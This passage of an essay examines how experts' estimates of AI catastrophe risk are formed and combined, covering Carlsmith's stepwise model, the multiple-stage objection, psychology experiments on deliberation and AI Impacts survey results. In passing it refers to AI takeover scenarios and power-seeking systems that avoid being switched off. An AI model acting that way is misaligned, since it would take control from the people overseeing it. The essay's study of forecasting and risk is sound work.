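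That gap could arise even if the superforecasters trusted their own steps, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three people judge two steps. The first says 20% and 90%, the second says 90% and 20%, and the third says 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and those medians multiply to only 4%, even though each person's answers are consistent. Multiplying a group's median answers to each step may therefore give a p(doom) that few of its members believe.

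Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him. He also doubted how much to defer to them on the final step, whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take over from humanity. He thought this depended largely on ethics, and a good record at forecasting elections does not settle ethical questions.

### The multiple-stage objection

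The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that this method of estimating makes almost anything look unlikely. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver put Trump's chances at 2%, and Trump won. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone does not show that Silver reasoned badly.

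One reason is that people do not fully take in the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. In a passage that Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages by his existing view of Trump instead of imagining how he would see Trump after watching him survive the earlier ones. An expert on AI could make the same mistake with Carlsmith's fifth step, where she has to assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. She might picture today's companies and regulators calmly fixing the problem, forgetting that in this scenario they have already failed several times.

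People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose that each of six steps really has a probability of 90%, given the earlier ones, but a cautious expert says 80% each time. She gets

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

when the right answer is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Each judgment looks only slightly low, but together they halve her total. The errors do not cancel because they all go in the same direction. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk, since they have learned to distrust anyone who says 90%.

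Adding steps makes the underestimate worse. An expert who never gives a step more than 90% can give at most 28% to an outcome that requires twelve steps, and at most 8% to one that requires twenty-four. If she counted every traffic light on her way to work as a step, she could reach figures that low for getting there tomorrow, which is nearly certain.

The reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster has split into steps, so it can make her too pessimistic about catastrophe as well as too optimistic. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six things must all go wrong, with a model by Soares in which any of several things is enough to cause ruin. The reluctance makes her too optimistic when she uses Carlsmith's model, but too pessimistic when she uses Soares's, because there survival requires a long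 list of successes. If there are six of them and our cautious expert gives each 80%, she will put survival at 26% and catastrophe at 74%. If she gave each 90%, she would put catastrophe at only 47%.

Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, as claims about how things could go well. But he kept the same structure, in which any one of these claims, if true, would prevent the catastrophe, so this version tests only the effect of the wording.

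### Routes that the steps leave out

Like Tomas's calculation, any chain of steps covers only one route to an outcome. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by the listed route) + P(catastrophe by any other route)

Carlsmith said that his product was a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, for instance, or a system might seek power without having all the abilities in his definition. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases and called the adjustment unprincipled. He left out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to do terrible things.

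Omissions of this kind can matter more than errors in the listed steps. If 10% is the right probability for Tomas's three steps, and the routes he ignored add another 5%, his answer is a third too low even though every number he wrote down was right. Someone who estimates the whole probability directly may allow for such routes without listing them. But she may also fail to think of them, and because she shows no steps, nobody can see what she left out.

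### Replies to the objection

Multiplying the probabilities is valid, because if a catastrophe by some route requires six things, its probability is exactly the product of the six conditional probabilities. The objection is that people choose and estimate the steps badly, which they can sometimes correct. An expert can imagine the earlier steps in detail before judging the next one, give a probability as high as 97% when she believes it, and add an estimate for catastrophe by other routes at the end.

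Yudkowsky goes further and recommends against this style of reasoning altogether. Carlsmith replies, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, although it can't be. A vivid account of an AI takeover may seem plausible as a whole because the listener never considers how uncertain each step is. An expert who gives such a story 30% may lower her estimate to 10% after going through it step by step.

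Each side has identified a real error, and the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. No outcome can yet show which is larger for p(doom). The objection justifies some suspicion of low probabilities reached by multiplying many moderate ones, especially where the author made no allowance for other routes. It gives much less reason to doubt a short calculation like Tomas's, because three steps offer fewer opportunities for the same mistake.

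Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their steps differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. An interviewer could check for problems by asking Tomas the same thing. If he multiplied his way to 10% but would have said 25% before he started, he should find out why. He may have overlooked a route to takeover, or he may have found the overall story more convincing than its parts justified.

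He can average the two figures. In the earlier example, the direct estimate had an error of 1.0 and the product an error of 0.8. If those errors were independent, the best weighted average would have an error of about 0.62. They would not be independent, because the same person made both estimates, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the best average would have an error of about 0.76, slightly less than the product's.

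### Twenty minutes and a long report

Tomas and Carlsmith both multiplied conditional probabilities, but Tomas did it during an interview and Carlsmith did it at the end of a long report, after more than a dozen people had commented on drafts. The reviewers fall between the two, because they had read the arguments but were answering a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that gave them somebody else's steps and asked for rough probabilities on loosely defined claims. Many of the figures in the reviews are therefore credences formed on request, one step at a time.

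With more time, people can improve a decomposition in several ways. If they are estimating a quantity, they can look up some of the parts. The students who misjudged the population of the United States would have done much better with an almanac. Carlsmith could draw on his colleagues' research into how soon powerful AI might arrive, but for most of his steps he had nothing comparable to look up. Extra time could improve his arguments for those steps, but it couldn't supply a measured value. Tomas would have the same difficulty if the interviewer gave him a month.

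With more time, someone can also try different ways of dividing the question and show them to people who disagree. Carlsmith's reviewers pointed out routes that his steps did not cover and definitions that were unclear. Definitions can matter a great deal. The superforecasters gave an 80% probability to his first step, but only 40% to artificial general intelligence by the same year. Those answers are compatible because the two terms mean different things, although Carlsmith wondered whether the difference was large enough to explain the gap. In a twenty-minute interview, Tomas might not notice that he had used two meanings of "surpass people at nearly all work" in the same calculation.

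But careful work over a long period does not remove every error. Carlsmith's estimate still changed with his mood after he wrote the report, and he worried that he discussed AI mostly with friends and colleagues, who were unusually concerned about it. If their influence raised his estimates of several steps at once, multiplying those estimates would have compounded the bias. Tomas may have fewer such friends. An interviewer comparing the two men's estimates should look at where the steps came from, whether their errors are likely to be related, and what each man did about the routes he left out.

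## Whether first answers are better or worse than considered ones

Tomas spent twenty minutes on his 10% and Ines spent five seconds on hers. Even if splitting the question into steps did nothing for Tomas, he had time to remember papers that Ines never thought of. That is a reason to expect his answer to be better, but psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse after thinking about their reasons.

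### Reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already judged. Before the rating, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who had written about their subject had a correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who had analysed the jams.

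The usual explanation is that people don't know exactly what makes them like a jam. When asked for reasons, they mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky it is, and then rate the jam on that basis. These reasons displace the ones that shaped their first reaction. Similarly, an AI expert in an interview might talk about competition between companies because it is easy to explain, and neglect a vaguer impression gained from years of working with the systems.

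Wilson and Schooler also gave 243 students information about courses. Some wrote down their reasons for and against taking each course, and others rated how every piece of information affected them. Both groups then made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who had only read the information. The students who rated everything seem to have treated trivial and important facts too much alike. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much* reports that they did worse than the students who wrote reasons, so giving experts a long checklist before asking for their p(doom) may make their answers worse.

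The jam experiment was small and has other weaknesses. Tastes are hard to describe, and most of the students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when their memories of the first ones may have faded. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons immediately after each jam and agreed more closely with the tasters, but five people are too few to show much. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

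Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that the attitude people hold after thinking about reasons may be better informed than their first one. They still expect harm, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being prompted to think about reasons. That is plausible for jam, which people have eaten since childhood. If someone's first reaction is poor, thinking about reasons could improve it.

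### Reasons for picking a basketball team

Halberstadt and Levine (1999), described in *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, tested forecasts, which are closer to p(doom) than preferences are. Self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games in one round of the American college championship, in 1995 and 1996. One group had to analyse each game and list three reasons for each prediction. The other had to follow their gut feelings and avoid analysis. The experts who gave reasons picked the winner 65.2% of the time, and those who followed their feelings did so 70.4% of the time.

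Over eight games, the difference is less than half a correct prediction per person. Both groups would have done better by always picking the betting market's favourite, which won 78.1% of the time.

Halberstadt and Levine suggested two explanations. Listing reasons may bring to mind particular facts about a team, such as an injured player, which people then weigh more heavily than the team's overall record. Alternatively, experienced fans may predict games by a practised skill that conscious analysis disrupts. Neither explanation fits p(doom) well, because AI experts have no record of earlier catastrophes to neglect and have not practised on hundreds of cases whose results they then learned.

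### Leaving the decision to the unconscious

Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made the bolder claim that people decide a complex question better if they turn their attention to something else and think about the question unconsciously. If this were true of probability judgments, it would favour standing credences. Ruth would have had years of unconscious thought about the question, whereas Tomas had to rely on deliberation.

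In a typical experiment, people see a long series of facts about four imaginary cars, one fact at a time. Some then think about the cars for a few minutes while others do a word puzzle, and everyone picks the best car. In one early study, 60% of those who had done a puzzle picked the car with the most good features, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated, the same share that guessing would produce.

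Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 psychology students, under the conditions the theory's supporters considered most favourable. Each student chose once after deliberation and once after a word puzzle, in random order. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among the students' first choices alone, the two figures were almost identical. Those results were about eight times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had the effect suggested by the experiments of the theory's supporters.

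They also collected 61 experiments of this kind, including their own. In 45 the groups did not differ significantly, in 12 the distracted people did significantly better, and in 4 the deliberators did. The results favoring distraction came mainly from small samples. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the average effect was practically zero. Acker's earlier analysis of 17 experiments, *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, had also found little evidence for the effect.

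But the replication gives little evidence that deliberation helps, either. Nieuwenstein and colleagues randomly assigned students either to think for three minutes or to stop when they were ready. Those who could stop took 23 seconds on average and chose the best option 56.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for those who had to think for three minutes. This difference, too, could easily be due to chance. The students had seen each fact for only two and a half seconds, so they may have had little left to think about. An AI expert who has read about the subject for years can recall much more in twenty minutes.

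Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that the students had already made up their minds while the facts were appearing. After the puzzle they may just have remembered their opinion, and during deliberation they may have looked only for reasons to keep it. If so, the students had formed many of the judgments in these experiments before anyone asked for them. However, they had been told to form an impression of each option as they went along, whereas few people who read papers on AI have been told to keep a running estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

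### Reasons against one's own answer

More thought improves probabilities if it makes people consider how they could be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 73 volunteers chose between two possible answers to questions such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. Earlier experiments had shown that people are usually too confident on such questions. When they say 90%, they are right only about 75% of the time, and when they say they are certain, they are right only about 80% of the time.

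The volunteers first answered one set of questions in the ordinary way. For each question in a second set, they had to fill in a table with every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rate how strong each reason was, before choosing an answer and giving a probability. Their probabilities matched their success rate much better on the second set. They were still overconfident, but mostly when they gave 90% or more.

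Koriat and colleagues then tried to find out which reasons had helped. They asked another 200 people to choose an answer and write down the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, before giving a probability. Only those who wrote a reason against their answer and none for it improved significantly. They got slightly more questions right and were slightly less confident.

Writing a reason in favour had no effect, and Koriat and colleagues infer that people look for such reasons anyway. Those who wrote one reason for and one against improved a little, but not significantly, perhaps because their reason against often only qualified their reason in favour. People found it hard to argue against themselves, and 11 of the 66 who had to write a contrary reason wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

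On this evidence, what people think about matters more than how long they think. Ruth has defended her 10% in many talks, but if she kept repeating the same supporting arguments, the talks may not have made her estimate any more accurate. Tomas could improve his accuracy more by spending two minutes considering why 10% might be wrong.

Asking Ines for a range before her best estimate will probably not help her much. Several established methods of questioning experts use this order, and interviewers might hope it brings the same benefit because people have to imagine extreme cases first. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested it with questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. They randomly assigned people to give their best estimate either before or after the lowest and highest plausible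 values. The order made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine tests, and neither order produced better-calibrated ranges.

Rewording the question may improve accuracy more. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work by Williams and Mandel, who found that people judged more accurately when the question named both possibilities, as in "How likely is a catastrophe rather than no catastrophe?"

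### Averaging two guesses by the same person

People can also benefit from giving themselves a second opinion. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call their method dialectical bootstrapping. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, considers which of her assumptions might be mistaken, and makes a second estimate from different knowledge. She then averages the two.

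*How to enhance the wisdom of one* (Bownds, 2009) describes a test of a method for improving estimates by averaging two guesses from the same person. In the test, 101 students at the University of Basel dated 40 historical events. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the average of the two guesses was 4.1% more accurate than the first guess, and that 72% of the students who used the method benefited. A control group simply guessed twice, and their averages were only 0.3% more accurate than their first guesses.

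The advantage comes from making different mistakes the second time. As with Ruth and Miriam, if both guesses have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error in their average has standard deviation

σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

If averaging a person's two guesses reduces the error by 4.1%, the errors in those guesses have a correlation of about 0.84. The control group's reduction of 0.3% implies a correlation of about 0.99, so its members had in effect made the same guess twice. If two people's errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging their guesses would reduce the error by 13%. An interviewer with time for another question will therefore usually do better to ask another expert.

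Waiting before the second guess also helps. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) report an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which a delay made the errors more independent and made averaging the two guesses more helpful, presumably because people had forgotten some of what they thought the first time. This should work for Ines, who may not remember next month what she said or why, though not for Ruth.

If Ines said 10%, then assumed that this was wrong, thought of a route to catastrophe she had overlooked, and said 20%, her two answers would average about 14% in log-odds. The experiment gives some reason to prefer that 14% to her original 10%, but no reason to prefer the 20%, since Herzog and Hertwig's gain came from combining the guesses.

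### Forecasters who take their time

Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. They gave probabilities for political and economic questions, mostly ones that would be settled within about a year, and could revise them as often as they liked until the outcome was known. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in "The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis" (2015) that people who spent longer on their forecasts tended to be more accurate, as did people who revised them more often. Frequency of revision predicted accuracy better than time spent.

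This doesn't show that Ines would improve if she took longer, because the forecasters chose how much time to spend, and the accurate ones also did better on tests of reasoning and were more open-minded. Suppose able people typically think for twenty minutes and miss by 0.8 in log-odds, while less able people think for five minutes and miss by 1.2. Slower forecasters will then be more accurate even if the extra fifteen minutes are useless.

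This problem is much smaller in the experiments on jam, basketball and general knowledge, because the experimenters decided who had to write reasons or guess again. The tournament's organisers assigned some things at random, including a short training course in probability that made people more accurate. But they did not randomly assign people to think for longer.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues examined revisions more closely in "Small Steps to Accuracy" (2020), using almost 500 questions from the same tournament. The best forecasters made frequent, small changes. Weaker ones tended either to confirm their initial forecast or to leave it alone for a long time and then change it a lot.

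Only someone who already has a credence can revise it, so this favours long-held credences, but only those that their holders keep revising. If Ruth has said 10% since 2019 without reconsidering it, she resembles the weaker forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues also found that the people who made small changes owed their advantage to better initial forecasts. Many of those forecasts must have been formed on request, since the tournament's questions were often about matters on which few volunteers would have had a probability beforehand. Some people evidently form good probabilities when asked, at least about events in the coming year.

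### An event without feedback

Unlike all these tasks, predicting extinction by 2100 can't be practised. This weakens the case for trusting first reactions more than it weakens the case for thinking before answering.

Quick judgments can be very good. The MIT Press Reader describes a study in which people watched ten-second clips of 13 college teachers and rated them on qualities such as confidence and enthusiasm. Their ratings correlated above 0.70 with the assessments of students who had spent a whole semester in those teachers' classes. But everyone has had a lifetime of practice at judging other people. Malcolm Gladwell, whose book *Blink* made such judgments famous, did no better than chance when he tried to predict from videos which marriages would last, although researchers who studied the videos carefully could apparently predict this. An AI expert's gut feeling about extinction is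 more like Gladwell's about marriages. She may have good instincts about whether a training run will fail, because she has seen many fail, but she has never found out whether her feelings about extinction were right.

Giving reasons is therefore less worrying for estimates of p(doom) than for ratings of jam. It made the students' ratings worse because their first reactions were good. If an expert's first reaction contains little information, she loses little by replacing it with an argument. But the reasons that come to her most easily may be the ones everybody in the field repeats. Careful thought could then make experts' answers more alike without making them more accurate, so averaging them would remove less of their error.

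Considering the opposite should also help with estimates of extinction risk, but it needs more care there than in a quiz. In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, someone who knew nothing about a question should have said 50%, so becoming less confident meant moving towards 50%. An expert who gives catastrophe a 10% probability is 90% confident that it won't happen. If she looks only for reasons against that expectation, she will probably raise her 10%. Someone who starts at 90% will probably lower it. These changes are improvements only if the experts were overconfident, and it isn't obvious that a person who knows nothing about AI should start from 50%. It would be safer to ask every expert separately why her figure might be too low and why it might be too high, since people who had to write one reason of each kind tended to reduce the contrary one to a qualification of the other.

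Thinking longer can't supply evidence that nobody has. A student guessing the date of a battle may recall half-forgotten facts on a second attempt. AI experts can draw on facts about chips, models and companies in the same way, so reflection may well improve their estimates of how fast AI will advance. They know far less about how a conflict with superhuman systems would end, so an hour's thought on that question may improve on a five-second answer only by exposing contradictions. That is still a modest reason to prefer the considered answer.

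### An experiment on old and new credences

These experiments vary how much people think, or what they think about, but the dispute over credences formed on request is about when people think. None of the experiments directly compares standing credences with fresh ones. Researchers could settle this narrower question with a randomised experiment based on the case of Nadia and Joel, who did the same thinking on different days.

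Researchers would recruit AI experts and write questions about events due within a year, such as whether a particular bill will become law or whether a company will release a certain kind of model. Each expert would spend five minutes on each question in a randomly chosen half of the set and record a probability. A week later, the researchers would ask for probabilities on all the questions. The expert would answer the earlier questions from memory and spend five minutes on each new one. Every answer would have received the same amount of thought, and because chance decided which questions each expert saw early, neither ability nor motivation could explain a difference in accuracy between the remembered answers and the new ones.

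News during the week would give the fresh answers an advantage, so the researchers should keep the gap short and avoid questions on which news is expected soon. They could also let some experts reconsider their earlier answers, to measure how much people gain from a second look, and give others five seconds to answer new questions, to measure how much people lose by rushing. Since many experts would answer the same questions, the researchers could also compare the average of the old answers with the average of the new ones to see whether either kind contains more shared error.

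The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that standing credences have errors of 1.0 in log-odds and fresh ones 1.25, the invented figures used earlier for the best pooling weights, and that each event has a 30% chance of happening. The researchers would then need about 5,300 forecasts, such as 53 from each of 100 experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in squared error at the 5% significance level. A survey of 50 people that found no difference would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

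Critics could object that a week-old answer to a researcher's question is a poor stand-in for a conviction held for years. The experiment would isolate the effect of an answer's age, but would leave out the reading, criticism and personal interest that often come with a long-held view. To include those, researchers would have to compare people who already had a figure with people who had none. That comparison would have the same problem as the tournament, because the people who had a figure may also be better informed or more careful.

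## What AI researchers' answers show about prior thought

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about AI experts comes from surveys that asked both what they expected and how much they had already thought about the subject. The main one is a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, and Grace and colleagues published its results in a journal in October 2025.

### Sixteen minutes for the future of AI

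The respondents had little time to work out their answers. Grace and colleagues paid them $50 each and estimate that the median person took 16 minutes. In that time, a typical respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for when AI would reach each of six or seven milestones, then answered several questions about AI's effects on society. The question about extinction came near the end, and few people can have spent more than a minute or two on it.

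Some of the answers look hasty. About 200 people gave lower probabilities for longer periods, such as 40% for a milestone within ten years and 30% within twenty. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. Grace and colleagues removed them, but had no similar way to catch careless answers about extinction, because a single number from 0 to 100 can't be inconsistent on its own.

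Sixteen minutes may be enough for someone who already has a view, so the survey asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. They chose from five answers, each with an example. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists the answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025.

| Answer | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Very little | Can't remember thinking about it |
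| A little | Has talked about it a few times |
| A moderate amount | Reads about it occasionally |
| A lot | Has thought enough to have views of their own |
| A great deal | Has a particular interest in it |

Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", but people who chose "a lot" also claimed to have views of their own. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the rest had no opinion until the survey asked for one.

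The question also doesn't distinguish having an opinion from having a number, so the amount of earlier thought is only a rough guide to who already had a credence. AI Impacts tests its draft questions by having people think aloud as they answer. Recording such sessions could show more directly how many people remember a number and how many form one on the spot.

### The same median from people who had thought little

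Grace reports that the people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about AI's impacts gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. She uses this to answer critics who suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part and so raised the result. People who have barely thought about AI's impacts are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about them. Since their median was also 5%, worried researchers cannot be the reason the overall median is that high.

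This survey's medians can stay the same even when the answers change a lot, which weakens the finding as evidence that earlier thought makes no difference. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can stay at 5% until half of them say 10% or more, and then jump to 10%.

A median can hide large changes in answers, as another question in the survey shows. It asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability for that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

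Medians can also exaggerate the difference between groups that gave similar answers. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% of researchers said 10% or more, and the median was 5%. Another random group was asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. In that group, 51% said 10% or more, and the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more probable, but someone who saw only the medians would think researchers found it twice as likely.

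The next survey produced a similar jump. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of a round the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the median on the general question doubled to 10%, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the extinction question, the share of researchers who said 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. Portfolio does not break down the answers by how much respondents had thought beforehand, so its figures cannot show whether the answers of those who had thought little still matched the rest.

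In 2023 the researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median of 9% on the extinction questions, which is about 0.6 above 5% in log-odds. The survey would look more alarming if a reader counted only their answers.

Grace and colleagues warn that such differences are hard to interpret. Thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about AI a lot because it worries them. Conversely, a researcher who read two papers in 2019, decided the risk was negligible and never returned to the subject might say she had thought about it "a little", despite having held a firm credence near zero for years. The gap between 5% and 9% could therefore exist even if thinking had never changed anyone's estimate.

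The comparison could show that one group is biased relative to the other, but it cannot show which is closer to the truth without an outcome to check against. It also does not measure noise, which would appear in the spread of the answers rather than their median. The survey's anonymised data are public, so researchers could compare the spread among people who had thought little beforehand with that among the rest. They would still have to separate noise from real disagreement.

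### A table that contradicts the rest of the survey

The journal article also contains a much more striking comparison, repeated from the preprint, but its figures conflict with others in the same article. According to a table in the appendix, 34% of the people who had thought little gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot.

The table puts 621 people in the low-thought group and 1,113 in the high-thought group. Its percentages imply that about 211 people in the first group and 790 in the second gave more than 10%, or about 1,001 altogether. In the whole sample of 2,704 people who answered this question, 38% gave 10% or more, which is about 1,028 people. That leaves only 27 for the 970 or so people in the middle, who had thought "a moderate amount":

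27 / 970 ≈ 3%

It is hard to believe that only 3% of the middle group gave a high probability when 34% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more did so. The conflict is slightly worse than it appears, because the 1,028 people include those who said exactly 10%, whom the table leaves out.

The next table in the appendix lists a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both groups. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median would be above 10%, so at least one of the tables is wrong. The tables also conflict on extremely good outcomes. In one, 68% of the low-thought group gave these more than 10%, while in the other that group's median is exactly 10%.

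The totals suggest that the mistake is in the table with the 71%. The 34% is also unreliable until someone recalculates the figures from the public data, although nothing else in the article rules it out. The medians of 5% and 9% on the extinction questions do not have this problem and suggest a much smaller difference.

The sizes of the two groups may still be correct. If they are, about 41% of the researchers had thought about the subject enough to have their own views before the survey, four times the share who chose "a great deal".

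### When the wording changes the answer

Random changes in wording give better evidence about how people reached their answers, because the groups that received each version should have been alike on average. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other half estimated the probability of this within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40.

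The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the group that supplied dates, but after 34 years in the group that supplied probabilities. The answers should have agreed, since both versions were about the same event. The difference had gone in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

At least one of these forecasts is eight or more years off from the date the evidence supports, whatever that date is. More than 800 people answered each version of the question, so the gap suggests a shared error rather than noise, but neither version looks like a leading question.

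The gap is also evidence that many respondents had no settled forecast. Suppose Ruth had believed for years that the chance would reach 50% in 2045. Asked in October 2023 how many years that would take, she would have answered 22. Asked instead for the chance within 20 years and within 40, she would have given a little under 50% and well over 50%. Both sets of answers point to about 2045, so if everyone had been like her, the two groups would have agreed. The gap does not show how many people were unlike her, because it could come from a few people who were very sensitive to the wording or from nearly everyone being slightly sensitive to it.

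Researchers could use the public data to test whether credences formed on request are more easily biased. Respondents reported how much they had thought about when such machines would arrive, and the survey randomly varied how they had to forecast the date. The claim would gain support if the gap between 17 and 34 years came mainly from people who had thought little, but the same gap among people who had thought a great deal would count against it. Only 7.6% chose "a great deal", so the estimate for that group alone would be imprecise.

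Another change of wording had an even larger effect, which is harder to interpret. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports that the gap persisted in the December 2024 survey, with dates of 2042 and 2098.

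Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that people who were asked about occupations had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Having just pictured the hardest case, they may have given a later date. That might have improved their answers by reminding them of an obstacle they would have forgotten, or worsened them by making one obstacle seem too important. Either way, their answers would have depended on what the survey had just led them to think about.

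*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. They don't prove that the p(doom) figures are as unstable as the dates. The three extinction questions gave fairly similar results, though they had much the same format and each asked for a single percentage.

### Lightning and the one-in-X scale

Changing a question's format can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates without special expertise how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. As Grace describes the study, some of them first saw the probabilities of other rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop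 of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

If AI researchers' answers were equally sensitive to how the question is asked, a median of 5% would reflect little more than the use of a percentage scale. Someone who thinks of extinction only as "unlikely" may pick 5% because it is a small number on a scale from 0 to 100. After reading the odds of a lightning strike, she might pick one in a million because it seems small compared with those odds, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

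Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this happened in her survey. People who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would have written 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see why they would write 5. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and they cannot all have meant tiny probabilities. She also knows of only one study that has found the effect, and points out that the lower answers might be less reliable.

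Her point about whole numbers counts against the idea that people had a tiny probability in mind and rounded it up. It is a weaker objection to the possibility that they had no number in mind, because then there was nothing to round. Someone turning "unlikely" into a percentage for the first time could easily choose 5%.

Grace also argues that people who have thought more about AI risk will have come across other rare events to compare it with, so if such comparisons reliably lowered estimates, these people should give lower figures. But their figures are similar or somewhat higher. This is useful evidence, though worry may lead people to think about AI, as she and her colleagues point out. People whose estimates fell to one in a million after they read about other risks would have had little reason to keep thinking about this one.

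The experiment is limited as evidence about AI experts for the same reasons that it is limited as evidence about format. Its participants were not AI researchers, whose training in mathematics may protect them from the effect, and it introduced the examples and the one-in-X scale together, so either could have caused the drop. Researchers could test both points by asking AI experts whether they already had a figure, then randomly assigning them to receive the examples, the scale, both or neither. Someone with a standing credence of 10% should write "1 in 10" on the one-in-X scale.

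### Knowing the arguments

People may misjudge how much they have thought about a subject, and they can think about it for a long time without learning much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew particular ideas from safety research, rather than how much they had thought about the subject. One idea was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent of the experts had at most heard of the term, though all of them knew about machine-learning algorithms.

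The survey did not ask for p(doom), although its title mentions it. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence agreed less with that statement (a correlation of −0.23). The difference was larger on whether we can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed, compared with 41% of the others.

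Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, many experts who form a p(doom) on request do so without considering arguments they have never heard, and their answers may be biased downwards. This would fit the lower median among AI Impacts respondents who had thought little about the issue.

However, the correlation is weak (−0.23), and it has another plausible explanation. About 9% of the experts worked on AI safety, and most of these had taken part in the fellowship programme where Field ran the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement about overstated risks at 1.57 on average, while academics rated it at 3.27. About ten people who know the terminology and are worried about AI could produce much of the correlation, even if knowing the terms made no difference to anyone else.

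Field also had people read one of four short texts and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Settled opinions would explain this, but so would the small sample and the coarse scale. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, and a five-point scale would miss a change from 5% to 8%.

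### An evening at Harvard

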